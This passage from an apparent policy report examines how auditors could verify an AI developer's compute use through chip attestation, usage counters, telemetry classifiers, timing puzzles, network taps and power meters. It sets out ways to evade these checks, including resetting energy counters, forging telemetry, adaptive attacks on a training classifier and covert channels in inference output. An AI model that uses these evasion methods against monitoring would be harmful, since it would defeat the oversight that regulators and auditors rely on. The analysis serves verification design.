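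Cloud companies offer trusted execution environments so that customers can use rented machines without exposing their data to the operator. But a developer that uses one to give an auditor evidence of its own work is often both customer and operator, and it chooses the code. The auditor would see a hash of a training program and learn only that some program with that hash had run. The Trusted Computing Group notes that such a hash becomes meaningful only when tied to something like a review of the code. Research code changes constantly, so an auditor would have to review many versions.

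### What NVIDIA's chips sign today

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything NVIDIA's attestation software reports about a chip. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU. Most concern the validity of certificates and reference files, such as whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The others include the hardware model, an identifier for the individual chip, the driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matches, and whether the measurements match the reference values. Two more give the state of the debugging functions and of secure boot, which restricts the chip to firmware with a valid signature. None of the 31 entries shows how long the chip has run, how much energy or memory it has used, or how many operations it has performed.

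According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, several of the company's network cards and its NVLink 6 switch chip can, like its GPUs, attest to their hardware and firmware. An auditor could therefore check much of a cluster's equipment, though still not its workload. These findings apply only to NVIDIA, so if a developer uses AMD's or Google's chips, an auditor would have to go through those makers' lists of claims in the same way.

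NVIDIA's chips report usage statistics through ordinary software on the server. The closest to a research record is accounting mode, which stores the running time and utilisation of each program that used the GPU. An auditor could rely on little of this. According to NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics*, accounting mode is off by default and switches off again whenever the driver unloads, and an administrator can clear the records of finished programs. The records also sit in a fixed-size buffer, so new ones eventually overwrite old ones even if nobody interferes.

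| Statistic | What it covers | Effect of reloading the driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting records | Each program's running time and utilisation | Erases the records and turns accounting off |
| Total energy | Energy use since the driver last loaded | Starts again from zero |
| Utilisation | The last second or less | None, since it keeps no history |
| Lifetime memory errors | Errors over the life of the board | None |

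A chip's energy total can mislead an auditor because the counter can be reset. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* describes the total as counting from when the driver "was last reloaded". Suppose the counter stands at 100 kilowatt-hours on the first of the month, and the chip uses 420 kilowatt-hours during the month. If the developer reloads the driver after the first 140, the final reading is 280. An auditor who subtracts the first reading from the last gets 180, less than half of the true figure, and cannot tell from the two readings that the driver was reloaded. An administrator could also report a false reading without reloading the driver, because the readings are unsigned.

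The memory-error count is an important exception. NVIDIA stores it on the board itself, which shows that its hardware can keep some numbers through a restart. But these numbers can sometimes still be lowered, since NVIDIA's *Data Persistence* notes that in some cases the user can explicitly clear information stored this way.

#### Fleet monitoring and location checks

In May 2026 NVIDIA released Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of its chips (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). A program on each server sends measurements such as power, temperature, utilisation and errors to an NVIDIA cloud service. The service also checks each chip's integrity daily or on demand. For that check, the chip signs measurements of its configuration, NVIDIA compares them with the expected values, and the customer sees a pass or a fail.

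NVIDIA describes the signature only for the integrity check, not for the usage data on the customer's dashboard. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, while older Hopper chips get monitoring without it. The service would still help an auditor, because it gives another company a copy of the usage history soon after the events. A developer that wanted to change last month's figures would have to falsify the data as the program sent them, which is harder to do consistently than editing a file later. But the service is optional, which TechSpot treats as a limit on its value, and customers choose which servers to install the program on.

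The trade publication Wccftech reported that NVIDIA had also developed an optional way to identify which country a chip is in. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, explain a common method. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer without the chip's secret key. In practice such checks usually identify little more than the country. They could support a developer's list of where its chips are, but they don't show what the chips do.

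### Requirements for a signed usage counter

To certify its total usage, a chip would need a counter that only rises and survives a restart. It would also need to sign the counter's value on request, with a signature that the auditor can trace to that chip. NVIDIA's chips already have certificates that make their signatures traceable, and they can sign a report that contains a nonce, but they lack a protected usage counter to include in the report.

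With such a counter, the auditor could measure a month's use without watching the chip, by asking for a reading at the beginning and end of the month, each with a fresh nonce. If the chip signs 41,200 busy hours and then 41,800, it was busy for 600 hours in between.

AI chips already have performance counters for operations such as memory accesses and arithmetic, which engineers use to diagnose slow programs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset these counters, and they propose "secure meters" that users can't control or reset. These meters might count arithmetic operations, data transfers or use of the chip's matrix-multiplication units. Counting operations would be more informative than counting busy hours, because a chip can be busy without doing much arithmetic.

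Keeping the count through a power cut is hard because flash memory, which holds data without power, is slow to write and wears out, so the chip can't update it after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running count in fast memory, copying it to flash at intervals such as once an hour, and using a capacitor to power one last copy when the electricity fails. Without that last copy, a developer could cut the power after 59 minutes of every hour and hide nearly all of the chip's work.

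One proposed design has no capacitor and rounds the chip's count up each time it starts. If it adds a full hour, cutting the power no longer hides any use. A developer that wants to exaggerate its use could restart the chip repeatedly and gain up to an hour each time, so the auditor would also want a signed count of restarts. Another design burns a tiny fuse for each increment, which nobody can undo. This suits numbers that stay small. Counting every hour over three years of use would take more than 26,000 fuses, and counting operations this way is impossible.

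Some of this may not require new chips. O'Gara and colleagues think that firmware or driver changes could implement certain mechanisms using features that chips already have. For example, an approved program in a trusted execution environment could read the performance counters and sign the totals. The record would cover only the time the program was running, and the designers would have to stop other software from resetting the counters. Nobody has yet established that existing counters and trusted execution environments are secure enough for this, and O'Gara and colleagues list it as a question for research.

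### Six hundred busy hours

Suppose the problem is solved, and each of a developer's 10,000 chips signs an accurate record that it was busy for 600 hours in a 30-day month. Together the chips were busy for 6 million of the 7.2 million available hours, or 83%.

The auditor can calculate the most operations that the chips could have performed. If a chip can perform at most 2 × 10^15 operations a second, it can perform at most 4.3 × 10^21 in 600 hours, and 10,000 chips can perform at most 4.3 × 10^25. That is less than half of the 10^26 operations at which the Illinois law starts to apply, so these chips alone can't have completed such a training run within the month. A chip's top speed depends on how many digits it uses for each number, and the auditor has to use the highest speed for the limit to hold.

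NVIDIA defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one program was executing on the chip. If a signed record of busy hours uses the same definition, a program that adds two numbers in a loop makes the chip 100% busy. The record would then be true even though the chip had done almost nothing.

The total doesn't show how many experiments were run either. Suppose again that an ordinary experiment takes 80 GPU-hours. Each of the following months would produce the same signatures.

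| How the developer used the 6 million hours | Ordinary experiments |
| --- | --- |
| One large pre-training run | 0 |
| Ordinary experiments only | 75,000 |
| 4,000 ordinary experiments, with the rest spent on replies to customers | 4,000 |
| The program that adds two numbers | 0 |

The signatures also don't show whether the experiments were training runs or evaluations, or whether people or AI agents launched them. The 600 hours are consistent with any AI-directed share from 0% to 100%, so they don't support a developer's report of 40%.

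The total is still a useful test of the developer's other records. If the log lists 100,000 experiments of 80 GPU-hours each, they would have needed 8 million GPU-hours. If the chips' total is lower, the log must be wrong or some of the work ran on other chips. The comparison also works for individual chips. If the scheduler record shows that jobs held a chip for 500 hours and the chip signs a record of 600 busy hours, at least 100 hours of work bypassed the scheduler. The opposite result, 600 hours in the scheduler and 500 on the chip, is usually harmless because jobs often leave a reserved chip idle.

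### Receipts for workloads

In work commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that would record which calculation contributed to which result, not just how long a chip was busy. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor, and all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. An attempt to open the enclosure would delete the secret signing key.

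The guarantee processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work, stating which data the chip processed and how. Suppose that four chips work together on one step of a training run:

1. Chip A performs 2 × 10^18 operations and sends its result to chips B and C.
2. Chips B and C each perform another 3 × 10^18 operations and send their results to chip D.
3. Chip D combines them, which takes 1 × 10^18 operations.

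The guarantee processors pass the receipts along with the data. The work behind D's result totals 9 × 10^18 operations (2 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 9). If each chip added its own work to the totals it received, B and C would both include A's work, and D's total would be 11 × 10^18. Petrie and colleagues therefore require the receipts to record where each contribution came from.

Repeating this procedure over a whole training run traces the finished model back to its initial random parameters. The developer could then prove that training took fewer than a stated number of operations without revealing the exact total. The receipts could include hashes of the training data, so an auditor could later confirm which data the run used.

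Receipts would be much stronger evidence for an experiment log than a monthly total. The employee who invented a run with a learning rate of 0.002 would have no receipt for it. Receipts could also help with counting, because they connect the pieces of a run that a developer splits into many jobs. Restarts and evaluations would still need a counting rule, as they do in any other record.

Receipts may not include the computation used to produce training data. A developer could generate text with one model on ordinary chips and then train another model on it. The receipts would cover the training but not the text generation. Petrie and colleagues call this an open problem but think it is likely solvable. They consider some related problems harder. For example, a network trained as a separate model may really be part of a larger system, and the guarantee processor has no straightforward way to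 detect this.

Receipts also wouldn't reveal why somebody ran a program. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in software, where a chip can't detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. They note that a chip can't establish who really benefits from a computation either. This limits any check of how a developer divides its compute. Receipts might show that a chip was producing text with a finished model, but not whether the text was for a paying customer or for the developer's own research agent.

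Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the proposal is feasible, but they call their descriptions of individual mechanisms rough sketches and expect that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years. They suggest starting with existing security features and a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras might provide most of the physical protection at first. O'Gara and colleagues' signed totals require less new technology, because each chip would only have to count its own work, but they too depend on secure meters that have yet to be developed and tested. With either kind of evidence, a total for all of a developer's chips also depends on whether the list of chips is complete.

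### Reasons to doubt a signed total

The auditor has to trust the company that made the chip. NVIDIA, for example, issues the certificates for its GPUs, publishes the reference values and runs the service that checks a chip's measurements against them. Even the verification service run by Intel, a competitor, forwards evidence about NVIDIA GPUs to NVIDIA and returns no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. If NVIDIA certified a key that didn't belong to a real chip, the auditor would accept signatures made with that key.

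The risk of a false report is lower when the chip maker and the developer are separate companies, because both would have to cheat. The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, which removes this protection. A developer such as Google, which designs the chips it trains on, would in effect certify its own usage figures. Petrie and colleagues want the designs of guarantee processors to be fully open, so that outsiders can inspect them. They also suggest that, under an international agreement, experts could take apart samples of finished chips to check that they match the design. These measures would help against a dishonest maker, but they would be expensive, and chip companies may not want to publish their designs.

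Someone in the supply chain could also copy a chip's secret key or add a hidden circuit. With a copied key, ordinary software could sign records that claim any number of hours of use. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its key internally, because a copy may remain outside the chip if the factory creates the key elsewhere and copies it in. A public register of keys and owners would expose a key that appears in two places. Hidden circuits are harder to rule out because modern chips are so complex that inspectors may miss one.

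The most serious objection is that the developer has physical possession of the chips. Researchers showed in 2025 that physical attacks on trusted execution environments are practical. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers didn't design the physical security of these environments for cases where the operator is the suspect and nobody inspects the machines.

How much this matters depends on whether the developer wants to overstate or understate its compute use. A developer that wants to overstate it has little need to attack the hardware. The padding in the earlier example took 32,000 GPU-hours. Chips that are busy for 600 hours a month are idle for 120, so the developer could run a trivial program on 267 of them during one month's idle hours, and the chips' signed records of the extra time would be accurate.

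Concealment is different because the developer would have to make chips under-report their work. Hiding a pre-training run of 28 million GPU-hours in one month would require false reports from at least 39,000 chips. This would be hopeless if each chip took an expert several days, but more realistic if the developer found a method that technicians could apply in bulk. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, which shows that people will modify chips on an industrial scale if it is profitable. The developer might find it easier to use chips the auditor didn't know about.

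The main technical defense against physical tampering is an enclosure that deletes the chip's secret key when someone opens it. Some commercial security modules already do this. It is harder for AI chips, which use hundreds of watts and need strong cooling, and most research on such protection concerns small devices like smart cards. The enclosure would also obstruct repairs and could delete keys by mistake. If this happened to one chip in a thousand each month, a developer with 10,000 chips would lose ten keys a month, and the auditor would have to decide how to treat the missing hours in those chips' records.

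An auditor may not need to prevent tampering if inspectors can detect it afterwards. Special seals and cameras could reveal tampering without a new chip design. Aarne suggests cameras whose recordings outside parties could check. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of their system would need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would then have to know who owns each chip and where it is, which a fully automatic system was supposed to make unnecessary.

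## Measuring compute from outside the developer's systems

Until chips can sign a total of the work they have done, nearly every usage figure reaches the auditor through software that the developer runs. The scheduler's database, the experiment tracker and NVIDIA's usage readings are all on the developer's servers, so an administrator could hide a month of research by editing all three consistently. An auditor therefore has good reason to want a record from outside the developer's systems.

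The chips stay in the developer's building, so no method is entirely independent of the developer. The table starts with the method that relies most on the developer's equipment.

| Method | What the auditor collects | What the auditor has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telemetry classifier | The chip's readings of its own power, memory and activity | The chip, and the server that passes on the readings |
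| Timing test | Answers to puzzles, and how long they took | That the answer came from the right chip |
| Network tap | Hashes of all traffic entering and leaving the cluster | That no data can leave by another route |
| Power meter | Electricity use | That no electricity arrives by another route |

### Recognising training from a chip's readings

A telemetry classifier predicts what a chip is doing from measurements the chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one to detect whether a chip is training a model. An auditor could use its predictions to check how a developer divides compute between training and other work, without seeing any model, data or code.

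The researchers read nine measurements per chip from NVIDIA's management software once a second, including utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds and data traffic to and from the server. The classifier cuts the record into 30-second windows and calculates 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. Four hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the statistics, then vote on how to classify the window. In the version meant for practical use, one group of trees separates AI work from everything else, and another separates training from inference. The trees that detect training don't use absolute levels of power and memory, so a developer can't disguise training just by holding a chip at the wattage typical of inference.

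Rahman and Tajdari ran about 1,400 jobs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. They disguised 421 of the 867 training jobs as something else. On runs held out from its training examples, their classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It missed about 1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others as training.

A 3% error matters most when training is rare. If 1% of a cluster's windows are training, the classifier will flag nearly all of them, but it will also flag 3% of the other 99%, so about three quarters of its flags will be false. An auditor who only wants a total can correct for this. If 20% of the windows are training, the classifier flags 22.2%, and the auditor can use the two error rates to recover the 20%. The correction depends on those rates, which could be different on the developer's own workloads. Rahman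 and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is a large part of what a commercial AI company runs.

#### Disguised training

Training is hard to hide because it uses about three times as much energy as inference to process the same text. The extra energy goes to backpropagation, which inference doesn't need and which takes about twice as much computation as producing the model's output.

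A developer can make training harder to distinguish from inference by mixing a little training into a lot of inference, but the training then takes much longer. If it hides each hour of training among 20 hours of inference, a pre-training run of 28 million GPU-hours would take 245 days on 100,000 chips instead of 12. An ordinary experiment of 80 GPU-hours would need only 1,680 GPU-hours of mixed work, which the same chips could do in about a minute. Measuring energy use is therefore a much better safeguard against a hidden frontier model than against hidden small experiments.

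In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to detect them. For each type of disguise, they also tested a classifier trained on the other types but not on that one.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on ordinary work only | Detected by a classifier trained on other disguises too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training at low utilisation | 11% | 59% |
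| Automatic control of utilisation | 0% | 80% |
| Training diluted with inference | 52–60% | 87% |
| Training spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Fine-tuning of all parameters by a developer that knows the classifier | Not tested | 87% |
| Fine-tuning of a few parameters by a developer that knows the classifier | Not tested | 43% |

In the last two rows, the attacker had the previous round's classifier. One attack placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that neither window was mostly training. Another ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. These attacks initially escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining on some of them made the classifier better at detecting the rest, but it still missed more than half of the fine-tuning done with LoRA, a popular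 method that changes only a few parameters. That figure is imprecise because it rests on three variants of one attack.

Rahman and Tajdari call a developer having this knowledge a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to the developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But in an agreed audit, the developer would normally have the classifier from the start, because it would want to inspect any program the auditor runs on its servers, and the auditor would struggle to defend a result from a secret test. The detection rates of 43% and 87% are therefore a better guide for planning an audit than the overall accuracy of 98.2%.

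The auditor can keep the timing of its measurements secret and choose new times for each audit. It can also store the raw readings and test them again with later classifiers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes this for stored network records, because an evader would then have to anticipate what future software can detect.

#### Forged readings

All these detection rates assume the readings are genuine. The readings pass through software on the server, and whoever controls the server can replace them, for example with readings saved from an earlier inference job. Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards that would prevent this: a protected way to read the values from the chip, signatures made with a key held in hardware, and a check that nobody has swapped the monitoring program. NVIDIA's chips don't sign usage readings today, so a developer that owns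 its servers can defeat the classifier without disguising any training.

The classifier is more useful when the developer rents its chips. A cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying server, so the cloud company can take the readings. To evade detection, the customer then has to disguise the work itself.

### Timing the answers to puzzles

An auditor who doesn't trust a chip's readings can give it a task and time the response. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) developed four such probes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* for cases where both the server and the chip's firmware may report false information. The probes are designed not to rely on the chip's own records because even high-end chips such as NVIDIA's H100 have no sealed usage log.

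In each probe, the auditor sends a fresh random puzzle, checks the answer, and times the response. A busy chip has less spare capacity, so it answers more slowly. Monfared and colleagues ran the probes on a T4, an older and smaller chip, and on an H100, alone and alongside language models generating text.

| Probe | What the chip has to do | Measured result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash search | Try inputs until one gives a hash below a set value, with a hash function that needs a lot of memory | On the T4, a model using 2 GB of memory slowed the answers moderately, and one using 9 GB slowed them more |
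| Repeated squaring | Square a large number again and again, where each step needs the previous result | Answer times on the T4 varied much less than for the hash search, and rose when a language model was running |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns until a result meets a set condition | On the H100, larger language models caused longer delays |
| Memory test | Calculate a hash from 60 GB of random data that the auditor has stored on the chip | On the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the server's memory instead |

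The probes complement one another because they use different parts of the chip. Repeated squaring uses general-purpose cores, while the matrix probe uses the specialised matrix units on which language models do most of their arithmetic. The auditor can check a matrix product without a similar chip by testing it with random columns of numbers, as in the proof systems described earlier.

Hash searches are slow to give a clear result because the time to solve each puzzle depends partly on luck. Suppose an idle chip needs ten seconds per puzzle on average. The standard deviation of the solving times is about equal to their average, so the average of 400 puzzles still has a typical error of 5%. The auditor could barely detect a job that slows the chip by 10%, even after more than an hour of continuous puzzles. Repeated squaring needs fewer samples because its times are more predictable.

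The memory test checks whether the auditor's 60 GB of data are still on the chip. A large training run needs most of a chip's memory, so if the data are still there, there is little room for anything else. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model that didn't fit beside the test data, some of the data moved to the server's memory and the answers slowed visibly. The test runs only at random moments and barely affects power or speed, whereas the other three run continuously and slow the developer's own work. But it permanently occupies 60 GB, three quarters of the memory on an 80 GB H100. Few developers would accept that on working chips, but it would suit chips that the developer claims are idle.

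Quick answers to the puzzle are better evidence than slow ones. A chip that is fully occupied with training can't answer as fast as an idle one, so a quick answer limits how much hidden work the chip could have been doing, as long as the answer came from that chip. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip was doing research, because a developer can delay it on purpose or run a pointless program alongside the puzzle.

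Another chip could have produced the answers, though. Monfared and colleagues' protocol makes it hard to pass the puzzles to a different type of processor, but accepts answers from another GPU of the same model. A developer could therefore use an idle H100 to solve the puzzles sent to a busy one. The auditor could make this expensive by testing all 10,000 chips on the developer's list at the same moment, since the developer would then need an unlisted idle chip for every busy chip it wants to cover.

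Monfared and colleagues did not set pass thresholds for particular chips or measure error rates, so nobody knows how often the probes would wrongly flag an honest developer. They tested the probes against models producing text, not against training runs.

### Hashing the traffic on the cables

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya alone, builds a complete verification system around the same kind of tap. The process would work as follows:

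1. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets, the small units in which networks send data.
2. It sends the hashes to the auditor through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, made of fused glass with no electronics, gives the developer a copy of the same signal, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave the building.
3. The developer stores the original traffic and writes a list of what it contains, such as a reply to a customer or a file download.
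4. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random.
5. The developer loads the matching originals into a small group of isolated computers inside the data centre. These check the originals against the hashes, re-run the declared work, and report little more than whether everything matched.

The auditor keeps a fixed record of all the traffic without seeing its contents. But as with short log entries, it could guess short messages by hashing likely ones and checking for matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could identify any plausible reply shorter than seven tokens within a month, and suggest that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

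The developer could also hide messages in legitimate traffic, for example by varying the gaps between packets or the numbers in their headers. The proposed device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and rewrites these header fields. The replacement values come from random numbers that the developer and the auditor generate jointly, so neither can choose them.

#### What the taps show about undeclared work

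Taps at the boundary don't record what the chips calculate, so they can't detect a developer secretly training a model if it sends nothing out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device prevents the export of results from undeclared work but doesn't directly prevent the work. They argue that if the auditor repeatedly confirms that the declared work took place, and this work would have kept the chips busy, little capacity remains for anything else. That argument depends on knowing how many chips there are and how fast they run.

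A developer could still send some results out covertly. Rounding differences can slightly change a language model's replies even when the developer runs it honestly, and a developer could use this variation to encode about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Removing the randomness from inference would prevent most of this leakage. A developer could also fake hardware failures and use the moment each reply breaks off to encode information, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about a kilobit per day.

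A kilobit a day is far too little to export a model, but it is enough to report research results. A final loss such as 2.63 fits into about ten bits, so the fake failures could encode the results of roughly a hundred hidden experiments a day. The taps would be much better at stopping a developer from secretly training and deploying a model than at stopping it from secretly learning which settings work best.

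Research clusters are also harder to monitor than the clusters for which Cankaya and colleagues designed the device, where they assume the traffic is mostly replies to customers. Code, datasets, measurements and remote logins also pass in and out of a research cluster, and Cankaya and colleagues leave open whether a developer could explain all of its outgoing traffic. Inference can run in separate groups of a few hundred chips, each behind its own tap, but a large training run may need one boundary around the whole cluster.

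#### Guarding the building

The taps are useful only if all data has to pass through them. A developer could bypass them by laying another cable, setting up a radio link or carrying out a disk. In his working paper, Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the taps' cables and the outer perimeter. Sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, and inspectors would check random samples of the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues also mention signals sent through the power lines or by changes in temperature. They leave the physical security to others, although their design depends on it.

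Nobody has yet built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits a second. They point out that other researchers have already built devices that rewrite packet headers at that speed, so the main remaining work is to combine and test the parts.

### Metering electricity

A chip can't calculate without electricity, so an auditor can use a meter on the data centre's supply to work out the most computation its chips could have done. The auditor can install and read this meter without using the developer's servers.

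The limit is loose because power use depends on the program. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each of which, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 0.3 kilowatts when idle and 1.0 to 1.4 kilowatts when busy. The meter records 7.56 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. Keeping all the GPUs idle would have taken 2.16 million, which leaves 5.4 million for work. Each busy hour adds 0.7 to 1.1 kilowatt-hours, so the GPUs were busy for 4.9 to 7.7 million hours. Only 7.2 million GPU-hours were available, so the reading is consistent with anything from 68% use to full use. That is a range of 2.3 million GPU-hours, enough for more than 28,000 experiments of 80 GPU-hours each.

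Extreme claims are easier to test. If the meter had recorded 2.2 million kilowatt-hours, the chips would have been almost idle, and a log with 75,000 such experiments would have to be wrong. A hidden pre-training run of 28 million GPU-hours would add at least 19.6 million kilowatt-hours, more than twice the metered total, which is too much to attribute to uncertainty. To hide it, the developer would have to use an unmetered supply, such as its own generators, or run it in another building.

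Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 programs on a single desktop computer and collected 13,571 pairs of power readings, one from the chip itself and one from a plug-in meter. For ordinary programs, the power at the wall was about 0.97 times the chip's reading plus 76 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. The chip's readings were therefore fairly accurate on a machine where nobody had tampered with them.

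The meter also revealed activity that the chip's readings missed. Some of the disguised training programs kept the computer's main processor busy while they hid the work on the GPU. During these programs, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific programs. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that wall meters would expose evasion that the chip's readings miss. This is plausible, but they did not report how much the meter improved the classifier's detection rate. Readings from a data centre with thousands of servers and shared cooling would also be harder to interpret than those from a single desktop.

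An electricity meter is probably most useful as a check on telemetry. A developer that replaces a month of training readings with idle ones would also have to explain why its electricity use didn't fall. Meters on individual racks would make the comparison more precise, because the forged readings would have to match the power used by each rack.

### Tracing a mismatch to a fault or to cheating

All of these methods will sometimes make an honest developer appear to be cheating. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya writes that a technical mismatch doesn't show what caused it. A hash can fail to match because of cheating, a cosmic ray or an error in the checking software. The audit won't deter cheating if the developer can blame every mismatch on a fault, but the developer will soon stop cooperating if the auditor treats every fault as cheating.

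An auditor can often narrow down the cause with further tests.

| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier flags training in a job logged as inference | An unusual inference program | Repeat the job and see whether the classifier flags it again |
| A chip answers a puzzle slowly | Network delay or overheating | Repeat at random times and compare with neighbouring chips |
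| Stored traffic doesn't match its hash | A damaged disk | Check a second copy, and test whether one flipped bit explains the difference |
| Re-running a job gives a different result | Rounding, or a software update | Re-run it on the same type of chip with the original software |
| The meter shows more electricity than the declared work needs | Hot weather, or a wrong estimate of chip power | Compare individual racks, and measure known programs |

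The rate of hardware failures is more informative than any single failure. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. At that rate, a developer that uses 6 million GPU-hours a month should report about 120 failures. If failures are independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than 150, so the developer would need to explain a month with 250. A developer could still report a few interrupted experiments as failures each month without making the total look unusual.

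The two sides need to agree on the procedure before the first mismatch, while neither knows whom a particular rule will favour. For example, they need to set the classifier's threshold in advance, because an auditor who chose it after seeing the readings could produce almost any number of violations. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for hidden training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would set a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

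The agreement also has to cover missing evidence. In Cankaya's system, a developer fails the check outright if it can't produce the original traffic for a chosen hash. This strict rule is needed because a developer could otherwise lose the records that would expose it. An honest developer can protect itself by keeping two copies. When a re-run gives a different result, Cankaya calls for an investigation instead, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical problem.

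Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical. Both sides would then follow agreed steps that reveal more information each time and end in a finding of either error or intent. In a company audit, the auditor might start with the fault logs and the second copy, then request a rerun on other machines, and only after that read confidential code or interview staff. Cankaya doesn't specify what a full investigation would involve, because he considers that partly a political question.

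### Treaty tools in a company audit

Cankaya designed his system for rival states. He assumes that each has the world's best hackers, may secretly alter chips during manufacture, and will never trust a processor made by the other. The isolated computers that check the traffic therefore come in at least three versions, one trusted by each state and one trusted by a third party, and they release a result only if all versions agree.

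A company audit can omit much of this. An auditor bound by confidentiality can read code and records on the developer's premises, as the Illinois law already allows, so it doesn't need a system that hides everything from it. It can also interview employees, some of whom may report misconduct. If the auditor trusts NVIDIA or an ordinary maker of network equipment, it doesn't need three sets of computers. Companies already use network taps for regulatory purposes. For example, Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network.

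Auditing published figures also has a different goal from enforcing a treaty. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the share of compute used for training, reveal too little to enforce a treaty that bans particular uses of AI. An auditor, however, needs to check these totals. Power meters and telemetry would be too coarse for such a treaty, but they may be enough to show that a company's reported split between training and inference is roughly right.

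Treaty tools are designed to detect hidden work, so none of them would expose padding with trivial training runs. The classifier would correctly label those runs as training, and the meter would record the electricity they actually used.

Deterrence also works differently for a company. Cankaya assumes that a secret cheater gives up when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of exposure exceeds the expected gain. If exposure would cost a company $200 million and a false figure would bring it $20 million, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough to deter it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43% of cases that used the hardest disguise it had not been trained on, well above that threshold. But no realistic detection rate is enough when exposure costs little, and the Illinois law would rarely penalise a company for inflating its count of experiments.

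For developers that rent their chips, the cloud company is the most practical place to start. It already measures server use for billing and maintenance, and can read the chips' telemetry without the customer's involvement. An auditor could ask it for monthly GPU-hours, electricity use and the classifier's estimate of the training share, and compare them with the developer's records. These figures are weaker evidence if the cloud company owns a large stake in the developer, since it may share the developer's interest in favourable figures. Developers that own their data centres have no such outside record, so the auditor would need its own meters, timing tests or taps.

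## Whether any work is missing from the records

An auditor can use a tamper-evident log to prove that it contains a particular run, but not that it contains every run. Inclusion and consistency proofs cover only runs that somebody entered, so a log with 12,000 entries can pass both checks even if the developer ran 20,000 experiments.

Completeness is the hardest of the five conditions to check, because a run missing from the log can't appear in any sample of it. The auditor needs a second source that every run affects, even if nobody logs the run.

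*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how governments could check one another's promises, divides omissions into two kinds. A developer can leave out work done on a cluster the auditor knows about, or it can use a cluster the auditor doesn't know about. A cheating developer will choose whichever is less likely to be discovered, so a thorough check of the known cluster achieves little if nobody looks for other chips.

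### Numbered entries and compulsory logging

The simplest safeguard is to number the runs as they start, so that the developer has to explain any gap, as with Slurm's job numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends something similar for paper records in drug factories. According to FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), bound notebooks with numbered pages make missing pages and unofficial notebooks easy to spot, and staff should account for every numbered form that the company issues. (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the US rules for making drugs.)

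Numbering runs in sequence exposes deleted records but not runs that were never recorded. A run receives a number only if its program contacts the log server. A researcher who runs the program without contacting the server therefore leaves no gap in the sequence, just as a laboratory analyst who writes on a loose sheet of paper leaves no gap in a numbered notebook.

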